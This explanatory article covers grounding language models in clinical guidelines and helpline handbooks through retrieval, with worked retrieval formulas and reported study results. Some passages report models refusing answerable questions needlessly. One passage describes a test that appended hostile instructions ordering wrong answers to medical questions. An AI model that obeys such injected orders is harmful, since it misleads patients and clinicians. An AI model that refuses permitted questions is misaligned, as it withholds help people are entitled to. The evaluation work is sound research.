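# Retrieval over clinical handbooks and ethical guidelines as a constraint on language models

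## Handbooks, codes of ethics and retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies a language model with documents to use in its answer. A program searches a collection for passages relevant to a user's question and adds them to the question, and the model writes its reply from the combined text. Developers of software for medicine, counselling, law and similar professions use RAG to connect a general-purpose model to a document that already governs human practitioners, such as a clinical guideline, a helpline's training handbook or a code of ethics. They do this to make the model's advice consistent with what the profession recommends and allows. They call such a model grounded, meaning that it answers from supplied documents and not only from what it learned in training.

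### Answering from training alone

A large language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights slightly after each error. Once training ends, the model has only those weights to answer from, and they contain no dated entries that an editor could look up and correct.

Zakka, Chaurasia and colleagues (2023) argued in *Almanac* that medical answers drawn from a model's weights are reliable only if correct statements outweigh incorrect ones in the training text. When a professional body revises a recommendation, that balance is upset because the old version remains in years of articles and web pages. The model learns the new version only through further training, which they described as prohibitively expensive for models with billions of weights.

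Language models invent claims for a related reason. Next-token training rewards plausible continuations, so a model can produce a fluent sentence about something its training text barely covered. Researchers call such sentences hallucinations when they are false, though definitions differ between studies. In tests by Zakka and colleagues, the March 2023 version of ChatGPT backed its statements with correct sources only 56% of the time. That model is long out of date, so the figure is only of historical interest.

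A model can also get every fact right and still say something that the person it stands in for may not say, because professions and volunteer services restrict roles as well as content. The National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American charity, runs a helpline that offers information and peer support, and NAMI's *Volunteer & Intern Handbook* (2022) rules out counselling, advice and referrals to particular therapists or lawyers. Under Crisis Text Line's *Policies and Guidelines*, even a volunteer with professional training in another counselling technique may not use it on the service. Next-token training does little to teach a model the limits for a given service, because the training text mixes pharmacy leaflets, case notes and forum posts without regard to who may say what to whom. A developer can describe the role in an instruction, but the handbook usually already describes it in more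 detail and with the organisation's authority.

### What the documents contain

A clinical practice guideline is a document in which a professional or public body recommends how to manage a condition. In 1990, the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, defined guidelines loosely as systematically developed statements to help practitioners and patients decide on appropriate care. By 2011, people were using the word for consensus statements, practice bulletins and expert advice, and a new committee tightened the definition. Under the institute's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), a guideline must rest on a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. To be trustworthy, it should also rate the quality of the evidence and the strength of each recommendation.

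A guideline gives instructions for defined cases. For clots in the large veins of the pelvis and thigh, for example, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells doctors to consider dissolving the clot through a catheter if the patient has had symptoms for less than 14 days, functions well, can expect to live a year or more and has a low risk of bleeding. A patient with a month of symptoms falls outside this recommendation. The recommendation is useless without its conditions, and finding them can mean searching a long document. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, loaded 300 NICE guidelines averaging 9,611 words each into a retrieval system. Hospitals add their own local procedures. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, worked with a set from University College London Hospital that averaged 746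 words. These short protocols adapt national advice to one institution's workflow.

Treatment manuals and training handbooks guide conversations in the way that clinical guidelines guide the care of a condition. A treatment manual describes, step by step, how to conduct a therapy or a support conversation. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of American crisis centres, has a supplemental guide that is close to a treatment manual. The guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, divides a call into three phases. The counsellor first makes a connection and establishes immediate safety, then listens, clarifies and draws up a safety plan, and finally wraps up and offers follow-up. Under the guide, counsellors should ask about suicide within roughly the first five minutes of a call, or the first five to seven messages of a text conversation.

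A code of ethics is a profession's written rules of conduct, on matters such as confidentiality, competence and when to refer a client elsewhere. It is more general than a guideline, and its principles can conflict in a single case. Helplines write similar rules for volunteers. The training manual of a crisis service in Calgary, Distress Centre's *Crisis Line Responder Manual* (2023), requires confidentiality but also has a "life or limb" policy. Under this policy, a volunteer who learns that somebody is at risk of harm must tell staff at once and take "appropriate measures", which may include disclosing the caller's identity and location. A search engine can find this rule, but the volunteer and staff still have to judge which measures are appropriate and whether to break confidence in a particular case.

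Best-practice examples show a good answer without stating the rule behind it. The 988 Lifeline, for instance, gives its counsellors video role-plays of the safety assessment. The equivalent for a language model is a stored exchange or a question with a good reply. Developers also use these for routine matters. Lewis, Thio and colleagues put sample answers into their instructions to show how a reply should cite a guideline and what to write when nothing relevant is found. An example conveys tone and proportion, which are hard to put into a rule, but it doesn't show which of its features matter. Someone who reads a good reply to a grieving widow has to infer whether the point was its brevity, its warmth or the question at the end.

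Real handbooks mix binding rules with background and training material. The Calgary manual contains a confidentiality rule, a seven-stage model of crisis intervention, lists of symptoms and an explanation of role-play. A trainee who reads it from the start can tell a binding policy from background on depression, but software that splits the manual into passages of a few hundred words may lose that distinction unless the developer labels the passages.

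### Where retrieval came from

The name and the original design come from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, a paper by researchers at Facebook, University College London and New York University. They joined two components. A retriever ranked 21 million passages of Wikipedia, each 100 words long, by relevance to a question, and a generator (a language model with 400 million weights, tiny by present standards) wrote the answer from the question and a passage together. For a question *x*, a possible answer *y* and a retrieved passage *z*, one version of the system computed

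p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

with the sum running over the top few passages. In words, each passage contributes to the probability of an answer in proportion to how relevant the retriever rates it. The researchers trained the generator and the question-reading half of the retriever together. Most later systems skip that step and simply paste the passages into the prompt of a ready-made model. The systematic review *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* describes the basic version as indexing, retrieval and generation.

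One experiment in the 2020 paper explains much of retrieval's appeal to people who maintain guidelines. The researchers listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each, once with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia attached and once with a 2018 copy. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. With the wrong year's copy, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. The researchers changed the answers by replacing the documents, without retraining the system, and a hospital that revises its sepsis protocol would like to be able to do the same.

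Almanac, from a group centred on Stanford, was one of the first systems to use retrieval to answer clinical questions. It fetched pages from a fixed list of medical websites, stored them in pieces of up to 1,000 tokens, and passed the closest matches to a general-purpose OpenAI model, which wrote an answer with citations. In the 2023 preprint, physicians graded its answers to 130 questions alongside ChatGPT's. Almanac scored 18 percentage points higher on factuality on average, with the widest gap in cardiology (91% against 69%), but the physicians preferred ChatGPT's answers 57% of the time. The comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval, since Almanac also had a calculator and ran on a different underlying model, and the physicians could probably tell the two systems apart by their prose. In a larger 2024 evaluation, with 314 questions across nine specialties, clinicians preferred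 Almanac's answers.

### Supplying information and restricting what the model says

People may attach a handbook to a model to supply information it lacks, such as this year's recommendation or a local escalation procedure, or to restrict it to saying only what the handbook supports. Discussions of grounding often conflate these two aims. The world-leaders experiment is about supplying information. A helpline that attaches its handbook to stop a chatbot from acting as a doctor wants to restrict the chatbot, which may already have every relevant fact in its weights.

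Lewis, Thio and colleagues wrote two prompts for their NICE system that show the difference between the aims. They instructed models without retrieval to use only information from NICE guidelines, and to reply that no relevant guideline was found if none was available. They gave models with retrieval passages to work from and instructed them to use only those. Both prompts restrict the model, but a model without retrieval can comply only by recalling from training what NICE recommends, and it has no text to check its recollection against.

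Retrieval can also supply passages without restricting the model to them. In their 2020 experiments, Lewis and colleagues looked at questions from one test set for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. The system still answered 11.8% of them correctly, partly because the generator could draw on what it had learned in training. That ability is useful for answering quiz questions, but in a service meant to take every statement from its handbook, it lets in outside material, and the wrong answers produced alongside the right ones make the problem worse.

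Almanac's most dramatic result also came from restriction. Zakka and colleagues appended hostile instructions, including direct orders to give incorrect answers, to 25 of their questions. They scored Almanac at 95% for safety on this test and ChatGPT at 0%. The added text lowered the query's similarity to the database entries below a fixed threshold, so Almanac declined to answer. The medical content of the retrieved pages had little to do with the result. Declining is a sensible response to sabotage, but it would be a poor response to a distressed person who phrases things in a way the handbook's writers did not foresee.

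### Off-guideline advice

From here on, "off-guideline advice" means advice that contradicts the governing document, omits something the document requires, or goes beyond the role it allows. The opposite is "guideline concordance", which means that the advice agrees with what the document recommends for the case at hand.

Suppose a support helpline's handbook requires staff to ask every caller directly about suicide and forbids them to give advice on medicine doses. Real helplines have similar rules. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in all conversations, and Physician Support Line's *volunteer faq* tells volunteers to send callers with medication questions back to their psychiatrist or primary care doctor. The imaginary helpline gives its volunteers a language model that answers their questions during a shift and drafts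 replies to text messages.

- **Contradiction.** A new volunteer types that a caller sounds very low and asks whether to bring up suicide. The model advises waiting until the caller mentions it. The handbook says the opposite.
- **Omission.** A texter writes that she has not slept properly for a week and cannot see the point of anything. The model drafts a kind reply about regular bedtimes and less coffee. Every sentence in it is sound, and the question about suicide is missing.
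- **Exceeding the role.** A texter asks whether he can take a second sleeping tablet tonight. The model drafts a reply with the maximum dose from the package leaflet, correctly copied. The helpline may not say it, however accurate it is.

Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. A reviewer can spot the contradiction by comparing the advice with the relevant page, but can notice the omission only by knowing what should have been there. The search can also miss the rule that applies to every conversation, because a message about sleep will tend to bring up passages about sleep, and the rule shares hardly a word with it. Checking for a set phrase would not reliably reveal the omission either, because the 988 guide lets counsellors ask the required questions in their own words as long as they draw out the same information. No test of medical accuracy would catch the error in the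 reply about the tablet.

What counts as an error also depends on the governing document. Nightline Association's *Suicide Calls* describes some helplines that ask about suicide in every call and others that wait for the caller to raise it. It also describes some, usually with professional staff, that will suggest considering medication. The same draft could therefore follow one service's guidelines and break another's. A model cannot learn one right behaviour for all helplines, which is a good reason to give it the handbook of the service in question.

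Attaching a handbook or code of ethics may reduce some errors more than others. In the Almanac preprint, the clear gain was in factuality. The 4.8-point rise in completeness (whether an answer left out important content) was not statistically significant. The grading scheme did not assess whether the speaker was entitled to give the advice. How reliably does grounding reduce contradiction, omission and overstepping, and does it reduce all three equally?

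## How a retrieved passage changes an answer, and why it does not bind it

The texter in the helpline example has not slept properly for a week and cannot see the point of anything. If a volunteer pastes her message into the system and asks for a draft reply, a search program has to find the rule about suicide among several hundred passages, and the model then has to act on it.

### From the handbook to the prompt

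Before anyone asks a question, the developer cuts the handbook into passages, or chunks, that the program indexes and retrieves whole. Long passages mix several topics and so match no single question well, but short ones can separate a rule from its conditions. Lewis and colleagues cut their NICE guidelines at the main headings, split any piece of more than 600 tokens at a subheading or paragraph break with an overlap of 50 tokens, and merged pieces of fewer than 200 tokens with their neighbours. This turned 300 guidelines into 10,195 passages. The helpline's handbook is much shorter, so suppose it yields 400 passages of similar length. One contains the rule that staff must ask every caller directly about suicide, and another has tips for people who sleep badly.

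When the request arrives, the program scores all 400 passages against it, usually by two methods. Keyword scoring rewards passages that share words with the request, and rare words count for more. The standard formula, BM25, gives a passage D this score for a query Q:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × tf(q, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [tf(q, D) + k₁ × (1 − c + c × |D| / L)]

The sum runs over the words q of the query. tf(q, D) is the number of times a word occurs in the passage, |D| is the length of the passage and L is the average length. The developer chooses k₁, which controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score, and c, which controls how much a long passage loses for its length. IDF, the weight for rarity, is

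IDF(q) = ln[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1]

where N is the number of passages and n the number that contain the word. Lewis and colleagues removed common words and reduced the others to their dictionary forms before scoring, so that "slept" would match "sleep".

If "sleep" occurs in 6 of the 400 passages and "week" in 80, their weights are 4.12 and 1.61. With k₁ at 1.5 and a passage of average length, three mentions of "sleep" multiply its weight by 1.67, so the sleep tips score about 6.9 points from that word alone. Ten mentions would multiply it by only 2.17. The suicide rule contains neither word and scores close to zero.

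Vector similarity can find passages that share a meaning with the request but no words. An embedding model, which is a neural network that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, converts every passage into such a list, or vector. The best single model in the tests by Lewis and colleagues produced 2,048 numbers per passage. The program converts the request in the same way, scales all the vectors to the same length, and computes the dot product

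u · v = Σ uᵢvᵢ

which is larger the more closely the two vectors point in the same direction. "Cannot see the point of anything" shares no important word with the suicide rule, but people write about hopelessness and suicide in similar settings, so the rule may rank high by this method.

A high similarity means that a passage matches the topic of the question, not that its recommendation applies. Lewis and colleagues illustrated a good match with a similarity of 0.95 between the NICE clot recommendation and a question about a patient with a month of symptoms, but the recommendation does not cover that patient. The passage is the right one to retrieve, but the model still has to work out that it doesn't apply.

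The program now has two rankings with scores on different scales. Reciprocal rank fusion merges them by ignoring the scores and using only the positions. Each ranking gives a passage 1/(60 + rank), and the program adds the two numbers. Say the sleep tips come 1st by keywords and 4th by vectors, and the suicide rule comes 12th and 2nd:

- Sleep tips: 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.0164 + 0.0156 = 0.0320
- Suicide rule: 1/72 + 1/62 = 0.0139 + 0.0161 = 0.0300

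The rule stays close behind despite its poor keyword ranking, because the constant 60 shrinks the differences between positions. First place scores only about 15% higher than tenth. Sixty is customary, and developers can change it. Lewis and colleagues also gave each ranking a weight, so one method could count for more than the other.

Many systems add a reranker, a second model that processes the request and one candidate passage together and estimates whether the passage answers the request. It can pick up connections that an embedding model misses, because the embedding model converts the passage into numbers before the request arrives. Reranking is slow, so developers apply it only to the best candidates from the merged list. In the NICE system, reranking increased the share of test questions for which the right passage came first from 70% to 81%.

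The program then joins the developer's instruction, the top few passages and the volunteer's request into one prompt and passes it to the model. If the developer allows three passages and the suicide rule ranks fourth, the model drafts its reply without the rule. The draft about bedtimes and coffee could then be faithful to every passage supplied and still omit what the handbook requires.

### Why the passage has influence and no veto

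Now suppose the search works and the suicide rule is in the prompt. The model still writes its reply one token at a time. For each possible next token i it computes a number zᵢ from all the text so far, including the instruction, the passages, the request and the part of the reply already written. It turns these numbers into probabilities:

p(i | text so far) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The software then picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Putting the suicide rule in the prompt changes the numbers zᵢ, often by a lot. But the exponential of any finite number is above zero, so no token becomes impossible, and nothing in this procedure compares the finished sentence with the handbook. An instruction to use only the supplied passages is also text in the prompt that makes some continuations more likely and others less.

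Suppose the model asks about suicide in 30% of its drafts without the rule in the prompt and in 95% with it. The passage greatly changes the model's behaviour, but one draft in twenty still omits the question.

Developers often set the temperature parameter to zero, which makes the software take the most probable token each time. Lewis and colleagues did so to keep answers close to the supplied text. This removes most of the randomness, but if the most probable continuation departs from the guideline, the model will produce it every time. A temperature of zero also does not guarantee stable answers over time. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a test case that gave the same answer in nine of ten runs at temperature zero. Three more runs six days later all gave the opposite answer.

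### When the document and the model disagree

A retrieved passage matters most when it contradicts what the model would have answered alone. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) deliberately created such conflicts in *ClashEval*. The models they tested are now several generations old, so their percentages are out of date, but the design is still useful because it separates two opposite errors.

They assembled 1,294 questions on six subjects. For the 249 questions about drug doses, they took the material from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians. They asked a model each question first without any document, to get its prior answer, and then with an excerpt that contained the answer. They also altered the excerpts, multiplying doses by ten factors from 0.1 to 10 and replacing names with near variants, invented names or comical ones.

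Prior bias is the probability that a model answers wrongly when the document is right and its prior answer was wrong. Context bias is the probability that it answers wrongly when the document is wrong and its prior answer was right. A model that ignored all documents would have no context bias but high prior bias, so a fair test has to measure both.

Context bias was the much larger problem. GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer in 61% of the cases where its own was right, and Claude Opus in 31%. When the document was right and the model's prior answer was wrong, each model kept its answer only about 4% of the time. (The paper's summary table lists context bias at half the 61% and 31% given here, which is consistent with calculating the rate over both kinds of conflict together.)

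A correct document did not guarantee a correct answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on the drug questions rose from 58% without documents to 86% with the unaltered excerpt, so it still got about one in seven wrong. Extra passages lowered some models' accuracy. When Wu and colleagues added four similar documents to the correct one, Claude Opus's overall accuracy fell from 94% to 84%, while GPT-4o's fell by only two points.

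The models were less likely to adopt an altered value when it was far from their own prior answer. For example, the reference page gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 30 mg, and GPT-4o's prior answer was 20 mg. It answered 30 when the document gave 30 and 45 when the document gave 45, but it went back to 20 when the document gave 300. A model's preference for the document also fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject, for every 10-point rise in the probability it assigned to its prior answer. GPT-4 kept closer to the document when told to adhere to it strictly than when invited to use its judgment.

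This pattern of resistance gives a professional service only partial protection. It filters out absurd errors, such as a tenfold dose, but lets through plausible ones, such as a dose 50% too high. Misprints can be absurd or plausible, but a superseded recommendation will usually look plausible because it was once official. Resistance can also lead a model to reject correct guidance. Some helplines wait for the caller to raise the subject of suicide, while much of the advice in a model's training text is to ask directly. The prompt may contain nothing to distinguish that local rule from one of Wu and colleagues' altered documents. A helpline with unusual rules would therefore want a model with a high context bias.

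Newer models still have this problem. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) gave models facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, but replaced the ones that led to the answer with false ones. The prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge. Of the questions Qwen3.5-35B had answered correctly without the supplied facts, it now got 8.2% right and 72.4% wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller and older model, declined to answer in most such cases. Pham Van and Tran then had each model write short notes from its own knowledge and supplied them alongside the false facts. With these notes, Qwen answered 67% of the same questions correctly, which shows that it still had the knowledge and that the false facts had kept it out of the answers.

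Pham Van and Tran also showed why no fixed policy towards documents suits every service. Let π be the share of documents that are right, and score a policy by its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. If it scores S₁ on right documents and S₀ on wrong ones, its average is

S(π) = πS₁ + (1 − π)S₀

which is a straight line in π. Qwen with an ordinary prompt scored 70.5 on right documents and −63.9 on wrong ones. Astute RAG, a method that has the model draw on its own knowledge first, scored 40.1 and −8.4. The two lines cross at about π = 0.65. Below that, distrusting the documents pays, and above it the ordinary prompt does better. A system that knows π and adjusts to it can match or beat both everywhere.

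π is close to 1 for a helpline's rules of conduct, because the handbook determines what its staff may do. It may be lower for the background chapters on medicines or local services, where facts go out of date. The case for following the document is also stronger where the model knows little, and hardly any model will know a single charity's escalation procedure from training. On 1,000 questions about housing statutes, a subject on which Qwen was often wrong, Pham Van and Tran's own system, which weighs the model's knowledge against the document, scored 2.0, while the ordinary prompt scored 11.4.

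Developers with access to a model's internal numbers can turn up a document's influence directly. Context-aware decoding runs the model twice, with and without the document, and replaces each token's number z by

(1 + α) × z(with document) − α × z(without document)

With α at zero, this is ordinary generation. A larger α gives more weight to whatever the document made more likely. Pham Van and Tran tested this on 267 questions that Llama-3.1-8B could already answer correctly, with false facts in the prompt. Ordinary generation gave a wrong answer 20% of the time. The rate rose to 48% with α fixed at 1, and to 70% with AdaCAD, a variant that raises α when the two runs disagree more. When the facts were right, AdaCAD scored 66.8 on their measure, compared with 55.7 for ordinary generation. The size of a disagreement shows that the document and the model conflict, but not which is right. Stronger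 amplification therefore helps a service only to the extent that the service can ensure its passages are correct.

### Whether models notice missing or conflicting evidence

A search program returns its best matches even when the collection contains no answer. Ideally, the model would then report that the answer is missing, and much recent work tests whether it does.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, gave the definition of sufficient context that most of this work uses. A question and its documents have sufficient context if the documents contain the information needed for a plausible, definite answer. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a program can check for sufficient context while the system is in use. When Gemini 1.5 Pro did this on 115 difficult examples, it agreed with human labels on 93% of them.

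The definition has a gap that matters for handbooks. Sleep tips contain a plausible answer to the question of what to write to somebody who cannot sleep, so a checker could well pass them as sufficient even when the rule about suicide is missing. The request doesn't mention suicide, so nothing in it would prompt a check for the rule.

Joren and colleagues found that adding documents made models decline to answer less often. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. On a hand-labelled set of questions, those two models and GPT-4o answered wrongly 3% to 14% of the time when the documents were sufficient and 15% to 40% when they were not. Passages that are on topic but lack the answer can lead to more wrong answers than no passages at all. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen,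 Hua and Xiao, 2026) cites a figure from the same work in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% without documents to 66.1% with insufficient ones.

Refusing whenever the documents fall short would mean losing many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly with insufficient context. Sometimes the model knew the answer from training, sometimes the documents filled a gap in its knowledge, and sometimes it guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. A helpline that has promised to answer only from its handbook might still prefer to refuse.

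The obvious fix is to tell the model to decline when the evidence is missing, and how well this works depends on what the model finds in the prompt. Three studies from 2026 give very different figures:

- Chen and colleagues told 12 open models, all small or medium-sized, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the unanswerable questions, and some refused more than a quarter of the answerable ones.
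- Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave a similar instruction to three small models. They answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but 13.6% to 74.3% when a fluent passage supported a wrong answer.
- Mohammadi asked three-part questions, on subjects such as visas and university admission, with material that covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts. After he added an explicit instruction to answer only from the material and admit gaps, the figure was 0%. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 90% to 6%.

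Much of the spread probably comes from how closely the supplied text resembles an answer. Chen and colleagues built many of their cases as near misses, with passages that named the right people and events but lacked the one necessary fact. Mohammadi's gaps were more clear-cut, and his pilot had only 30 cases, all of which he wrote himself. A handbook is more likely to produce near misses, because its passages share a vocabulary and many concern callers in distress.

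Even with the instruction, the models in Mohammadi's test made a subtler error. They tended to overstate the material, turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a flat requirement of 6.5. One grading model flagged such additions in 2% of the covered parts of Haiku's answers, and a stronger grading model flagged them in 17%. Clinical guidelines depend on these differences in strength. NICE tells doctors to "consider" the clot treatment, and a model that changed this to "should have" would depart from the guideline while citing the right page.

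Retrieved passages can also conflict. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction between documents and declined to answer, while many other models relied on a single document. But it had the highest rate of needless refusals, at 26%, which a volunteer with a caller on the line would quickly notice.

Models' internal states seem to contain information about the quality of the evidence that their replies mostly don't reflect. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models sets of five documents that contained one answer, none, or two contradictory ones. They replaced real names with invented ones so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Prompts that asked the models to refuse or to report a conflict did little better than chance for most of them. Smaller models tended to answer regardless, and larger ones often refused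 when they should have answered. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the numbers inside a single layer of each model, taken before the model had written anything. This classifier identified the right case 69% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, while a similar one that used only the words of the documents scored 36%.

Developers can act on this by taking the decision away from the model that writes the answer. Chen and colleagues built a small, separate scorer that judges the passages before generation. It ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence more reliably than a frontier model asked directly. Google's newer system for businesses, which Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, searches repeatedly until it has sufficient context. Both approaches should reduce guessing,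 but they may still miss a rule that the question gives no reason to look for.

### The on-guideline rate

The two steps, finding the rule and following it, fit into a simple formula. Let r be the probability that the governing rule is among the retrieved passages, and f the probability that the model follows the rule when it is there. When it isn't, the model may still give on-guideline advice from its training, or because another passage points the same way. Call that probability b. The rule is either retrieved or not, so the two cases add up:

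on-guideline rate = rf + (1 − r)b

With illustrative values of r = 0.92, f = 0.95 and b = 0.60, the rate is 0.874 + 0.048 = 0.922. Most conversations have more than one turn, however. If each turn succeeds or fails independently, the chance of ten turns without a departure is 0.922¹⁰, or about 0.44, so more than half of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one departure.

The assumption that failures are independent is probably false. Turns in a conversation share a topic, so a search that misses a rule once may well miss it again, and an early mistake stays in the prompt and can influence later replies. If failures cluster completely, so that a conversation is either all good or all bad, the chance of a conversation without errors rises to 0.92. With partial clustering, it would be between 0.44 and 0.92. Clustering also means that each bad conversation contains more errors.

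In the example, the rate depends more on following the rule than on finding it. One more percentage point of f adds 0.92 points to the rate, while one more point of r adds only 0.35, because the model often gives acceptable advice without the rule. The value of f also depends on how strictly one defines following. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old recommendation together with the text of the updated guideline, for 1,709 revisions, and asked for the current advice. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases, gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, and incorporated the full revision, with every relevant condition, in 77.9%. Leaving the old version in the prompt makes the task harder than usual, and a language model did the grading. Still, these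 results are a reason not to assume that f is close to 1 when a strong model has the right page.

The table shows how the result moves when one or two of the values change.

| Case | r | f | b | On-guideline rate | Ten independent turns without a departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Only full incorporation counts as following | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
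| Rule hard to find | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Rule hard to find, other passages distracting | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.003 |

Grounding helps only if the on-guideline rate exceeds that of the same model without documents, which we can call b₀. If a failed search does no harm, so that b equals b₀, the condition reduces to f > b₀. The model merely has to do better with the rule than without it. But a failed search still fills the prompt with other passages, and the results on insufficient context suggest that these can pull b below b₀. The condition then becomes

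r > (b₀ − b) / (f − b)

When b₀ is 0.60 and b is 0.30, retrieval has to find the rule at least 46% of the time to be worth having. In the last row of the table it finds the rule less often than that, and the resulting rate of 0.56 is worse than the model's 0.60 with no handbook.

The texter's message could easily belong in that row, since it resembles the sleep tips much more than the rule about suicide. A developer who knows that a rule applies to every conversation can put it in the fixed instruction instead of relying on the search. Then r is 1 for this rule, whatever the texter writes, and the on-guideline rate is f. If f is 0.95, ten independent turns would all follow the guideline about 60% of the time.

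## Answers with and without the guideline

The direct way to test whether a guideline improves a model's answers is to ask the same model the same questions with and without retrieval, then grade both sets of answers. Many studies make a looser comparison, between a system with retrieval and a different model or doctors, and attribute the whole difference to the guideline.

### The oral cancer experiment

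Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, ran the looser comparison first and then the direct one. They wrote 50 questions on the 156-page German national guideline for mouth cancer, dated March 2021. Of these, 22 asked for facts, 17 asked how strong a recommendation was or how good the evidence behind it was, and 11 asked for a clinical decision or described a patient.

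The first round tested six systems. One was a version of GPT-5 with the guideline uploaded, another searched the scientific literature, and four were open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with nothing attached. Three surgeons scored the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5 against a reference answer from the guideline. The system with the guideline averaged 3.80 and the other five averaged 2.83. But it also ran on a stronger model than most of the others, so the difference can't be attributed to the guideline alone.

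In the second experiment, each of five models answered every question twice under the same instruction, once alone and once with five passages from the guideline in the prompt. The search for these passages, much like the one in the helpline example, merged keyword and vector rankings by reciprocal rank fusion and then reranked the best 20 candidates. Claude Sonnet 5, whose developer had no model in the comparison, served as the LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the reply, with no indication of which model had written the reply or whether that model had the guideline.

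| Model | Accuracy without guideline | Accuracy with guideline | Gain (95% confidence interval) | Answers with a hallucination, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | +0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36%, 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | +0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64%, 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | +0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58%, 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | +0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26%, 2% |
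| GPT-5-chat | 4.18 | 4.48 | +0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28%, 4% |

With the guideline, accuracy across all five models rose by 0.64 points and the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 42% to 4%. A hallucination was a claim that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or included made-up specifics. The accuracy gains were large for the three weaker models, but the intervals for DeepSeek and GPT-5 include zero. Retrieval also narrowed the range of the models' average scores from 0.78 points to 0.14, so on these questions a small model with the right pages did about as well as a large one.

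Other results in the same paper suggest that strong models need the guideline too. GPT-5 started at 4.18 on a scale that ends at 5, so it could gain at most 0.82 points. It gained 37% of what was possible and Mistral gained 59%, a much narrower contrast than 0.30 against 0.94 points. Vollmer and colleagues then tried 25 further questions drawn from the guideline's recommendations. On these, DeepSeek gained 1.24 points and GPT-5 gained 0.64, both statistically significant. A strong model seems to benefit less only when it already knows the answer, and how often it knows the answer depends on the questions. On 20 questions about a second German guideline, which covers bone death in the jaw as a side effect of certain drugs, the average gain was 1.07 points and hallucinations fell from 40% to 4%.

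The starting figure of 42% is somewhat doubtful because of the instructions, which told every model to give recommendation grades where possible and to say when it was uncertain. A model without the guideline could give grades only from memory, which encouraged made-up specifics that the judge then counted as hallucinations. The surgeons in the first round had flagged far fewer hallucinations, in 1.3% to 10.0% of answers from the four models without the guideline and 7.3% from the GPT-5 system with it, a worse result than three of those four. Vollmer and colleagues don't consider the two rounds comparable, and the grading did change between them. The judge recorded a large drop for every model, so it is fairly clear that hallucinations fell with the guideline, but a tenfold reduction has been shown only with one judge and one set of instructions.

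### Graders who can tell which answers had the guideline

Blind grading keeps a grader's expectations out of the scores. In the first round, Vollmer and colleagues hid the names of the systems, but citations could still reveal which one had the guideline. That system cited the guideline in 89.3% of its answers, while the others named a source in 6.0% to 25.3% of theirs. For the second round, a program deleted citations and references to sources from all the answers, and the surgeons guessed whether the model had used the guideline for each answer. They were right 98.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

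When graders know which answer is which, their scores reflect both the quality of the answer and their opinion of retrieval. A surgeon who expects the guideline to help may read a vague sentence generously in a grounded answer and mark the same sentence as an error in an ungrounded one. A sceptic may do the opposite. Adding graders doesn't help if they share the same expectation, and strong agreement between them doesn't rule out this bias. The three graders here agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.965 out of a maximum of 1.

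The surgeons gave the GPT-5 system with the uploaded guideline an average of 3.80 in the first round and 4.78 when they rescored its answers without the citations. That rise of 0.98 is larger than the entire effect of retrieval in their ratings, which was 0.61. Comparing answers only within the same round, as Vollmer and colleagues did, corrects for surgeons becoming more generous overall, but not for their becoming more generous towards only the grounded answers.

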